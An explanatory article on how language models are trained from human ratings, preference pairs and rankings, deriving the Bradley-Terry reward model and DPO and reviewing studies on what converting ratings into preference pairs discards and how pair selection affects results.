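# Pairwise, scalar and ranked human feedback for training language models: what conversion discards, and training without preference pairs

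## What kinds of feedback do people give, and how does a model learn from them?

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Given a prompt, such as a user's question, it writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In the first and longest stage of training, it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. This makes it good at continuing text but not reliably good at answering people, so developers train it again on human feedback. People, or other models standing in for them, judge its responses, and training makes responses like the ones they judged good more likely.

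An annotator can score a response, mark it good or bad, rank several responses, or choose between two. Choices between two have dominated, and Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) still describe them as the common basis for aligning language models with what people want in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*. Developers who have scores or rankings often convert them into pairwise choices before training. What this conversion loses depends on how a model learns from each form of feedback.

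Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the classic method of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to turn its model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. A team of 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The contractors then ranked several outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. Finally, the fine-tuned model answered prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO made high-scoring answers more likely. Labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than 100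 times as many parameters.

The policy is the model being trained, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the model, usually made after supervised fine-tuning, and training keeps the policy close to it.

### Five kinds of feedback on one example

Suppose the prompt is "Why is the sky blue?" and the model writes four responses. Response A explains clearly that air scatters blue light more than red. Response B gives the same explanation in clumsier words. Response C claims that the sky reflects the sea. Response D is about tomorrow's weather. An annotator scores them 7, 6, 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 7.

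| Kind of feedback | What the annotator does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Gives one response a number on a fixed scale | A 7, B 6, C 2, D 1 |
| Preference pair | Chooses the better of two responses to one prompt | A over B |
| Graded comparison | Chooses, and says how strong the preference is | A slightly better than B; A much better than D |
| Ranking | Orders three or more responses to one prompt | A, B, C, D |
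| Binary label | Marks one response good or bad | A good, B good, C bad, D bad |

Four responses yield six possible preference pairs. Meta collected over a million comparisons for its chat models, graded from "significantly better" to "negligibly better or unsure". According to *Llama 2* (2023), the share of near-ties rose sharply during the project because the models improved and annotators had to choose between two good responses.

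Ratings and binary labels each apply to a single response, so they can be used as unpaired feedback, without a second response to the same prompt. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a way to train on binary labels and argues that they are cheaper, faster to collect and more abundant than preference pairs.

Statisticians divide these judgements into ordinal and cardinal. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, call a measurement cardinal when the evaluator enters a number and ordinal when the evaluator compares items. Ordinal feedback gives only order, so the ranking A, B, C, D fits ratings of 7, 6, 2 and 1 just as well as 7, 6, 5 and 4. Cardinal feedback also gives the size of the differences. In the first set of ratings, the gap between B and C is four times the gap between A and B. That reading relies on the strong assumption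 that one point means the same all along the scale and for every annotator. A graded comparison carries some cardinal information about the gap between two responses but none about their level, since an annotator could also rate one terrible answer "slightly better" than another. A binary label carries level and little else, since it marks both A and B as good without showing which is better.

### Two ways to train a reward model

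A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, $r(x, y)$. Developers usually build it from the language model itself. For example, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) added a final layer with a single output to their fine-tuned summarization model. The form of feedback determines the loss, the quantity that training minimizes.

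With ratings, the natural choice is regression: the model should predict the number that the annotator gave. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, rescale ratings from the 1–7 scale to values $a$ between 0 and 1 and minimize the average squared error

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rating}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(\sigma(r(x,y)) - a(x,y)\big)^2\right],$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

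A preference pair supplies no number to predict, so the model needs an assumption about how hidden scores give rise to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one response is a logistic function of the difference between two scores:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big).$$

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points gives the chance that one beats the other. Write $y_w$ for the response that the annotator chose and $y_l$ for the one passed over. Training then maximizes the probability of the observed choices, or equivalently minimizes

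$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\right].$$

Suppose a half-trained reward model scores responses A, B, C and D at 2, 1, −1 and −2. For the pair "A over B", the difference is 1, the predicted chance of that choice is $\sigma(1) = 0.73$, and the loss is 0.31. For "A over D", the difference is 4, the predicted chance is 0.98, and the loss is 0.02. If the annotator had chosen D over A, the loss would have been 4.02, and training would have changed both scores sharply.

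Under regression, the same scores are linearly rescaled to give targets of 1, 0.83, 0.17 and 0 for A, B, C and D. The model's outputs after the logistic function are 0.88, 0.73, 0.27 and 0.12. The output for B is below its target, so a training step raises the model's score for B. A step on the pair "A over B" lowers that score, because the pair records only that B lost to A. Pairs in which B beats C or D raise it again, so B's final score depends on the mix of pairs.

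The pairwise loss also doesn't fix the overall level of the scores. Adding 10 to all four scores leaves every difference, and so every predicted choice, unchanged, though the same shift would be a large error under regression. Stiennon and colleagues had to fix the level by hand after training, setting the average score of the human-written summaries in their dataset to zero.

Training on comparisons also requires deciding how to treat ties and mistakes. Bansal and colleagues discarded pairs that the annotator called equal, reasoning that the pairwise loss cannot learn from them. But ties don't have to be discarded. Christiano and colleagues counted each one as half a choice for each response, which draws the two scores together. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that annotators answer at random 10% of the time. Under the plain Bradley-Terry model, the chance of a mistake shrinks toward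 zero as the gap between two responses grows, but people still make some mistakes when the gap is large. In the example, the assumption raises the predicted chance of someone choosing D over A from about 2% to about 7%.

The Bradley-Terry model can also misrepresent the preferences themselves, because it assumes that their log-odds add up. If A beats B 73% of the time (log-odds of 1) and B beats C 88% of the time (log-odds of 2), the model implies that A beats C 95% of the time (log-odds of 3). Wills and colleagues prove that preferences fit the model exactly when the log-odds add up in this way for every three responses. Circular preferences violate this condition, and preferences with a consistent order can too if their strengths don't add up. A larger network doesn't help, because no set of scores could reproduce such preferences.

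### The training objective and the partition function

With a reward model in hand, the aim is a policy that earns high scores without straying far from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL, which is the average of $\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly divergence is penalized. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) explain that this penalty keeps the policy's responses varied and within the range where the reward model's scores are still valid. In their experiments on writing style, where annotators judged only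 style, the penalty also kept the text coherent.

This objective has an exact solution. Combine the two terms into one average and divide by $-\beta$, and the task becomes to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right]$$

for each prompt. The product $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. Dividing by its sum over all responses makes it one:

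$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The quantity to minimize, in terms of $\pi^*$, is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The term $\log Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. Its probabilities are the reference model's probabilities, each multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

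Suppose the reference model can give only responses A to D, each with probability 0.25, and $\beta = 1$. If their rewards are 2, 1, −1 and −2, the best policy gives A with probability 0.70, B with 0.26, C with 0.03 and D with 0.01. Halving $\beta$ weakens the penalty for moving away from the reference model and raises A's probability to 0.88.

The normalizing constant $Z(x)$, called the partition function, is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's responses. In the toy case, that average has four terms and equals 2.65. For a real model, it covers every possible response. GPT-2, the 2019 model that Ziegler and colleagues fine-tuned, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows roughly $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens. Estimating $Z(x)$ by sampling is also impractical, because a few rare, very good responses dominate the average. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*,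 Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) calculate that with $\beta = 0.1$ and normally distributed rewards, a usable estimate would take about $10^{40}$ samples per prompt.

### Why DPO needs pairs

PPO never computes $Z(x)$. It approaches the best policy by trial and error, at the cost of running several models at once and sampling responses throughout training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the separate reward model and the sampling. Their method, DPO, starts from the formula for $\pi^*$ and solves it for the reward:

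$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The logarithm in the first term is the implied reward, written $h^*(x,y)$. It measures how much more likely the policy makes a response than the reference model does, on a log scale. Some papers include $\beta$ in the definition. In the toy case, the best policy's implied rewards are 1.02, 0.02, −1.98 and −2.98, which are the original rewards each lowered by $\log Z(x) = 0.98$.

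Because the shift is the same for every response to a prompt, it drops out when one response's reward is subtracted from another's:

$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta\,\big[h^*(x,y_w) - h^*(x,y_l)\big].$$

The difference in rewards is exactly what the Bradley-Terry model needs. Put the right-hand side into the pairwise loss, replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, whose implied reward is $h_\theta$, and the result is the DPO loss:

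$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)]\big)\Big].$$

Each $h_\theta(x,y)$ is the logarithm of $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, which can be computed from the probabilities the two models assign to $y$. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so all implied rewards are zero and each pair has a loss of $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Each training step is meant to raise the probability of the chosen response and lower that of the other, and the step is larger the more the other response's implied reward exceeds the chosen one's. Since the loss depends only on the difference between the implied rewards, it can fall even while both responses become less likely, as Wills and colleagues point out. Rafailov and colleagues show that $Z(x)$ also cancels for whole rankings under the Plackett-Luce model, which extends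 Bradley-Terry.

A single rating doesn't allow this subtraction. If the reward is set equal to the 7 that A received, $\beta \log Z(x)$ remains in the equation as an unknown that differs for every prompt. This is the technical reason for using pairs when a developer fits the policy directly to stored data, as DPO does. It doesn't apply to RLHF with PPO, which needs only a number for each response, because a reward model can supply that number whether it learned from ratings or pairs.

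The cancellation is harmless in one respect, because Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions predict the same choices and have the same best policy if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. Rewards of 12, 11, 9 and 8 would lead to the same policy as 2, 1, −1 and −2. But changing the gaps between rewards can change the best policy even when the order stays the same. With rewards of 2, 1, 0 and −1, C makes up about 9% of the best policy's answers instead of 3%. We can't tell from one annotator's choice of B over C which of these two sets of rewards is right.

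### Why early researchers preferred comparisons

Researchers favoured comparisons years before DPO, at first for reasons to do with the people giving the feedback. Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players by showing contractors two video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asking which was better. Contractors typically took three to five seconds to answer. The researchers write that they chose comparisons mainly because, in their experience, people found it much easier to compare consistently than to score consistently.

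They also tested how comparisons affect learning, using a simulated judge that knew the true reward to rule out human inconsistency. On the robotics tasks, a reward model that learned from comparisons worked much better than one fitted to the exact scores. On Atari, neither was consistently better. They attribute the difference to the scale of the rewards, which varied widely in the robotics tasks and made regression hard, whereas they had clipped the Atari rewards. A scale from 1 to 7 also limits the range in advance, so the robotics result is weak evidence about rated text.

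Researchers training language models also collected comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues report in a footnote that people struggled to make consistent fine distinctions when asked for an absolute number, and that comparisons were almost as useful as such scores in synthetic tests. They had annotators pick the best of four texts, so that the time spent reading each prompt covered more texts. The researchers agreed with each other on the best text only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Stiennon and colleagues used pairs and trained their labelers more carefully, and the labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. The study still used a 7-point scale to evaluate the finished summaries.

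Work on evaluating chatbots gave another reason to use comparisons. Some annotators score more generously than others, so one person's 5 can be another's 6. *ACUTE-EVAL* (2019) notes that comparisons are robust to this bias because the same person judges both items.

In an early study, Shah and colleagues gave seven tasks to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 100 people per task. Some workers entered numbers, while others saw the same items in pairs and chose the larger. The researchers then converted the numbers into pairwise choices to compare error rates. Direct comparison produced fewer errors and took less time on all seven tasks. For example, the error rate for distances between cities was 17% with direct comparison and 46% with numbers, and the median time for counting spelling mistakes was 144 seconds with direct comparison and 525 seconds with numbers.

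The experiment shows that collecting scores can be worse than collecting comparisons, even though scores contain the order. Shah and colleagues suggest this is because people do not compare two things by first scoring each. Comparisons had the smallest advantage when workers rated advertising taglines, which have no correct answer, a task close to judging a model's responses. Workers disagreed with one another 29% of the time in comparisons of taglines and 31% in converted scores. Each comparison also yields only one bit of information, so Shah and colleagues recommend comparisons only where their noise is low enough, and advise running a small trial first to find out.

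In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) ran such a test on text and found neither ratings nor comparisons clearly more reliable. Sixteen students rated German-to-English translations on a 5-point scale and fourteen compared them in pairs. Ratings scored 0.23 and comparisons 0.24 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Correcting for how generously each person scored raised the figure for ratings to 0.28, and pairwise comparisons have no equivalent correction. People found comparing slightly easier and were somewhat more consistent with themselves, though with so few raters the difference in consistency could be chance.

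The ratings then trained the better reward model. Reinforcement learning with a regression model improved the translation system by 1.1 points on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, against 0.8 with a Bradley-Terry model. The study used small models and only 800 translations, but it compared the two kinds of feedback directly on text. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) objects that the papers promoting pairwise preferences for language had not evaluated how reliable the signal was. That is a little unfair to Stiennon and colleagues, who did publish agreement rates, though agreement on comparisons alone cannot show that ratings would have done worse. Matrenok and colleagues now disagree with Christiano and colleagues, remarking in passing that human feedback is easier to collect on a rating scale.

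## What is thrown away when ratings become preference pairs?

Because DPO trains on preference pairs, a developer with ratings must decide which responses to pair and then discard the ratings. Researchers call the preferred response in a pair "chosen" and the other "rejected".

UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset, shows how much this conversion can discard. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (*UltraFeedback*, 2023) gathered 63,967 prompts and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, respond to each one. GPT-4, standing in for human raters, then read the four responses together and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. In a check on 400 pairs of responses, GPT-4 agreed with individual human annotators 60% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another. Guessing would give 33%, since ties counted as a third option.

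In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) used this dataset to train a 7-billion-parameter chat model with DPO. They averaged the four scores of each response, took the response with the highest average as chosen, and picked one of the other three at random as rejected. This reduced sixteen scores per prompt to one ordered pair and left half of the responses out of DPO training. They picked the rejected response at random, rather than taking the lowest-scoring one, because they wanted more variety and a harder task for the model. Their documentation is unclear about how they handled ties for the top score. In the description of the method, the rejected response comes from the lower-scoring ones, while in the description of the dataset it can be any of the remaining three.

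### Four conversion rules

Some developers pair the best response with a random other, and some pair it with the worst. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes best against worst as the conventional choice when a reward model scores responses that the policy has written. A developer can also keep every pair with unequal ratings. Cui and colleagues seem to have done roughly this for their own reward model, which they trained on 340,025 of the 383,802 possible UltraFeedback pairs. Ties would explain the missing 11%, though the paper doesn't give a reason.

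The remaining rule keeps only pairs whose ratings are far enough apart. Cui and colleagues used a version of it on Stanford SHP, a dataset of community votes on forum posts, keeping a pair only if one response had more than twice the score of the other. Developers also filter graded comparisons this way. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta's annotators for Llama 3 graded each preference on four levels, but Meta used only the top two levels for training and treated them as equal.

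For the question about the blue sky, responses A to D have ratings of 7, 6, 2 and 1. Suppose a second prompt asks for a birthday message to a colleague, and the same annotator gives four middling responses, E to H, ratings of 4, 4, 3 and 3.

| Rule | Sky question (7, 6, 2, 1) | Birthday message (4, 4, 3, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Best against worst | A over D | E or F over G or H, picked arbitrarily |
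| Best against a random other | A over B, C or D | E over F, G or H, though E and F are tied |
| All unequal pairs | All six pairs | E over G, E over H, F over G, F over H |
| Gap of at least 2 points | A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D | None |

### What the pairs no longer contain

Every rule discards the size of the gap between ratings. Pairing the best response with the worst might produce "A over D" and "E over G", and these records look the same even if the ratings differ by six points in one pair and one point in the other. Requiring a minimum gap excludes the closest pairs, but gaps of 2 and 6 points are still recorded the same way if both meet the minimum.

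Converting ratings to pairs also discards how good each response was in absolute terms. A preference between two good responses is recorded in the same form as a preference between two bad ones. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) took a small Llama model that averaged 5.9 bold headings per response and used DPO to train it to prefer responses with three headings over responses with two. Afterwards it wrote 81 headings per response, turning nearly every word into one. The pairs indicated that more headings were better, but not that three were enough. When the researchers instead fine-tuned the model to imitate the three-heading responses, it wrote 4.4 headings per response.

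A tie is also informative, because it means that training should not favor either response over the other. Most rules drop ties, and Liu and colleagues object that this wastes samples that annotators spent time on. In their experiments, including a certain share of tied pairs improved the reward model. Picking a random opponent without checking for ties is arguably worse than dropping them, because it can turn the equal ratings of E and F into a strict preference.

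Rules that keep one pair per prompt also discard responses. When the best response is paired with the worst, DPO never trains on B, although B earned a 6. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* that the loss then does not depend on any other response to the prompt, including those about as good as the winner.

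Converting ratings to pairs also discards the shared scale for responses to different prompts. B can lose with a 6 while E wins with a 4. A developer could see from the ratings that the responses to the birthday prompt are mediocre and that the model needs better examples there. The pairs can't show this because those for one prompt have no response in common with those for the other.

UltraFeedback also loses the separate scores for its four criteria, because they are averaged before responses are paired. A response that scores 1 for truthfulness and 5 on the other three criteria averages 4.0, so it beats one that scores 3 for truthfulness and 4 on the others, which averages 3.75. Sun and colleagues note that the criteria often conflict in this dataset. *Helpful or Safe?* (2026) argues that a single verdict forces a choice between values whenever helpfulness and safety conflict.

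### What conversion gains

Some of what conversion removes is noise, such as the difference between strict and generous annotators. If a generous annotator rates responses A and B 7 and 6, and a strict one rates them 5 and 4, both sets of ratings become "A over B". Conversion also removes the effect of avoiding the ends of the scale, provided the annotator keeps the responses in the same order.

Converting ratings to preferences works only if the same annotator scored both responses. Suppose A is the better response, but a strict annotator gives it a 5 and a generous one gives B a 6. The conversion then produces the false preference "B over A".

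UltraFeedback meets the condition, because GPT-4 scored all four responses in one call. Cui and colleagues designed it this way to keep the standard from drifting between calls. They also collected an overall score for each response in a separate call, and trained a second reward model on those scores instead of the joint ones. The second model predicted human choices less well on one of four test sets (62.0% against 65.2%) and about equally well on the others. They suggest that the joint scores may have worked better because the responses were scored together, or because four separate criteria give a more precise assessment.

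Pairs also make it easier to combine datasets. Cui and colleagues pooled UltraFeedback with three other datasets, including the forum votes and a set of plain choices, into 749,702 pairs. Where the data included a score gap, they kept it as a rescaled margin in the reward model's loss.

### How DPO weights the pairs

DPO has no such margin. Write $m$ for the difference between the implied rewards of the chosen and the rejected response, $m = h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)$, so that the loss on one pair is $-\log \sigma(\beta m)$. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(z)$ is $-\sigma(-z)$, and the reference model is fixed, so its terms drop out. The gradient is

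$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\Big].$$

The bracket gives the direction of the step, and the factor $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$ in front weights the pair. This weight depends only on the policy's current margin $m$, and the ratings do not appear in either term.

With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight is 0.05 at the start of training, when every margin is zero, and 0.027 at a margin of 10. These weights are the same for "A over D", rated 7 and 1, as for "E over G", rated 4 and 3. The resulting steps still differ because the texts differ, not because one preference was stronger.

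The two pairs also have the same target. If the ratings were true rewards, the best policy would have a margin of $6/0.1 = 60$ on the first pair and $1/0.1 = 10$ on the second. But the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so training continues to push E and G apart beyond 10 until other pairs counteract this or training ends. One converted label per pair isn't enough to determine whether repeated choices by many people could restore the missing strengths.

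Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, calculate how this affects training. They assume that the gradients of the two responses are about equally long and nearly at right angles, which they say is roughly true of large models. Under these assumptions, a DPO step on a pair early in training raises the expected rating of the policy's responses in proportion to the gap between the pair's two ratings. A step on "A over D" should therefore raise it about six times as much as a step on "E over G". DPO's loss can't take the gap into account and weights both pairs equally, so Jin and colleagues favour wider gaps when they select the pairs.

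### When both responses are better or worse than the policy's own

Losing the absolute scores matters most when both responses are better, or both are worse, than what the policy now writes. Suppose its usual answer to the sky question would earn a 4. Training on "A over B" lowers the probability of B, although B would be an improvement. Training on "C over D" raises the probability of C, the false claim that the sky reflects the sea. Matrenok and colleagues call these conflicting updates and cite them as a reason to train on absolute scores, as their own method does.

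Pairs of bad responses can still help, however. Geng and colleagues filtered UltraFeedback to exclude responses from models about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger, then trained that model and its 8-billion-parameter relative on the rest. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses lowered the two models' average scores on eight benchmarks by 3.8 and 7.8 points, respectively. DPO on the same responses, paired with even worse ones, raised the averages by 1.2 and 0.6 points. The gains are small, but they suggest that a model can learn from the difference between two bad responses without imitating the better one.

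Another problem is that the DPO loss can fall while both responses become less likely. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −50 and the rejected one −52, and after some training the policy gives them −55 and −72. The margin relative to the reference model has grown from 0 to 15, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.20, but the policy is now about 150 times less likely to write the chosen response than it was at the start.

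Matrenok and colleagues cite Pal and colleagues (2024), who observed this joint fall in practice. Probabilities must sum to one, so the probability that the two responses lose goes to other text, which may be text that nobody rated. Matrenok and colleagues, citing Razin and colleagues (2025), warn that this drift can make long training unstable or ineffective. Movement toward unrated text isn't always harmful, because a model can only improve on both responses in a pair by writing something that isn't in the pair. But the pairs can't ensure that the probability goes to better responses.

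### Which pairs train the best models

Even if the loss ignores ratings, they can still influence training through the choice of pairs. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested whether the chosen or the rejected response matters more. They started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open 8-billion-parameter model, and used a reward model to sort five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt into tiers from best to worst. Their main measure was AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares responses with a baseline model's and the score is corrected to remove the advantage of longer responses.

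When the chosen response was always the best one, rejecting the worst response instead of the second-best raised the win rate only from 33.6% to 36.5%. When the rejected response was always the worst one, improving the chosen response from the second-lowest tier to the best raised the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. In another test, Pan and colleagues kept the chosen responses the same and changed the rejected ones. This more than tripled the average gap between chosen and rejected responses and added 0.8 points. Better chosen responses at about the same gap added 7 to 9 points.

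They also offer a theoretical reason. Let $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ be the distributions from which the chosen and rejected responses come. If the two are drawn independently, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

A response's rating affects training only through how often the response wins or loses. Two sets of rejected responses that differ only in text that almost never wins can lead to much the same policy, because $\pi_w$ is close to zero for that text in both cases. Pan and colleagues add that an earlier study by Khaki and colleagues (2024) found similar results whether the best response was paired with the worst or with a random other, so Zephyr's random choice probably did little harm.

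Geng and colleagues reached a different conclusion with the same starting model. Tülu 3's developers had GPT-4o score strong models' responses to 271,000 prompts, then paired the highest-scoring response to each prompt with a lower-scoring one. Geng and colleagues used no ratings. They paired each response by a 3-billion-parameter model with one by a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family, and matched Tülu 3's average on 11 benchmarks. In their analysis, the size of the quality gap between the two responses matters most, as long as the chosen response is not much worse than what the starting model writes.

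The choice of measure may explain part of the disagreement. Pan and colleagues found their large effects on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, raising the chosen response from the second-lowest tier to the best added only about one point.

The score gap between the two responses in a pair can also be too large. Xiao and colleagues sampled up to 200 responses per prompt from each of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, scored them with a reward model, and paired the best with the worst. Sampling more responses did not improve performance lastingly and often reduced it. They then marked seven points in each prompt's score distribution (the minimum, the maximum, the mean, and one and two standard deviations on either side of the mean) and trained each model separately on each of the 21 possible pairings, producing 84 policies.

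The most reliable pairing matched a response two standard deviations above the mean with one two standard deviations below it. Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on these pairs had a win rate of 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2, about 3 points higher than when it was trained on the best and worst responses. Pairing two good responses, at two and one standard deviations above the mean, gave only 34.6%. Pairing the best with the worst gave the lowest training loss of the pairings Xiao and colleagues tracked, which they take as a sign of overfitting. They recommend using the best of all the samples as the chosen response and the worst of only five as the rejected one. With this rule, performance mostly kept rising as the number of samples grew.

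The choice of rejected response can affect training even when the candidates have the same score. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 to 72 billion parameters to write code, keeping the prompts and the correct, chosen solutions fixed. Every rejected solution failed at least one test, so all would get the same pass-or-fail score. In all 18 combinations tested, models learned to code better when the rejected solutions came from smaller models than when they came from the model being trained. For the 14-billion-parameter model, replacing its own failures with those of a 1-billion-parameter model raised success on new problems from 59.7% to 63.3%.

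Cai and colleagues attribute much of this to how likely the reference model is to write the rejected solution. To test this, they drew eight failures per prompt from a single small model and favoured either the less likely or the more likely ones, keeping only prompts where the selected failures passed the same fraction of tests and had similar lengths. The less likely failures led to 63.1% success and the more likely ones to 61.9%. They suggest that likely failures tend to be nearly correct. If the task is to return the largest number in a list, a program that returns the smallest gets the main point wrong. A program that fails only when every number is negative is almost identical to the correct one, so DPO has little to contrast. A conversion rule that uses only scores treats these two failures the same when they pass the same share of tests.

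## Can strength of preference be recovered from choices alone?

A single preference pair doesn't show how much better the chosen response is, but repeated choices between the same two responses might. People choose more consistently when the options differ more in value to them. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) counts this among the most robust findings in psychology, and it extends to matters of taste such as favourite colours. So if 95 of 100 people choose response A over D, but only 73 choose A over B, the gap between A and D is probably larger.

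The Bradley-Terry model turns such choice rates into numbers. If a share $p$ of the choices favour the first response, the difference in scores is

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A rate of 50% means no gap in score, 73% means a gap of about 1, and 95% means a gap of about 3. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) restate a standard result in *Iterative Data Smoothing* that, if the model holds, the best-fitting scores converge to the true ones, up to a constant shift, as comparisons accumulate. Ordinal labels would then contain cardinal information, so nobody would need to ask for ratings.

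Strong preferences take the most labels to measure. Raising the choice rate from 73% to 74% adds 0.05 to the gap, while raising it from 98% to 99% adds 0.7. With 100 labels, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 0.2 at a rate of 73% and about 1 at 99%.

### What choice rates measure

The meaning of a score gap inferred from choices depends on why people choose inconsistently. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that leads to the Bradley-Terry formula. Every response has a true score, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the annotator always chooses the response with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, choice rates across annotators follow the formula. The gap between two true scores is then measured relative to how much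 annotators disagree.

The gap inferred from a choice rate depends on the assumed distribution of annotators' biases. Under Bradley-Terry, a pair with a 99.9% choice rate has a gap about seven times that of a pair with a 73% rate. If the biases are normally distributed instead, the first gap is about five times the second. Comparing gaps across prompts also requires the biases to have the same spread for every prompt. If annotators' biases vary twice as much on medical questions as on spelling, a true gap of 6 between two medical answers produces the same 95% choice rate as a gap of 3 between two spellings, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives 3 for both.

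Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out that without any assumption about this noise, we can't even tell from choice rates which option is better. Suppose 80% of users prefer response A to response B by 1 point, and the other 20% prefer B by 9 points. A wins 80% of the comparisons, so Bradley-Terry scores it 1.4 higher than B. But on average, users value B 1 point more.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, object that how consistently people prefer a response does not measure how much the difference matters. Nearly everyone would choose a response without an obvious spelling error over an otherwise identical one with it, and an accurate medical answer over a dangerously wrong one. The Bradley-Terry gaps would be about the same, although the medical correction matters far more. The spelling correction could even get the larger gap, because an annotator without medical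 training may miss the dangerous advice but will rarely miss the typo.

Response times could supply some of the missing information, since people decide faster when the gap between the options is larger. In the example with the 80% majority, the minority feels strongly, so it should choose quickly. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that the majority's choice is at least as good on average, whatever the distribution of the noise, if one condition holds. At every moment, the fraction of the minority who have decided must be no more than $p/(1-p)$ times the fraction of the majority who have, where $p$ is the proportion of people in the majority. For an 80% majority, that factor is 4.

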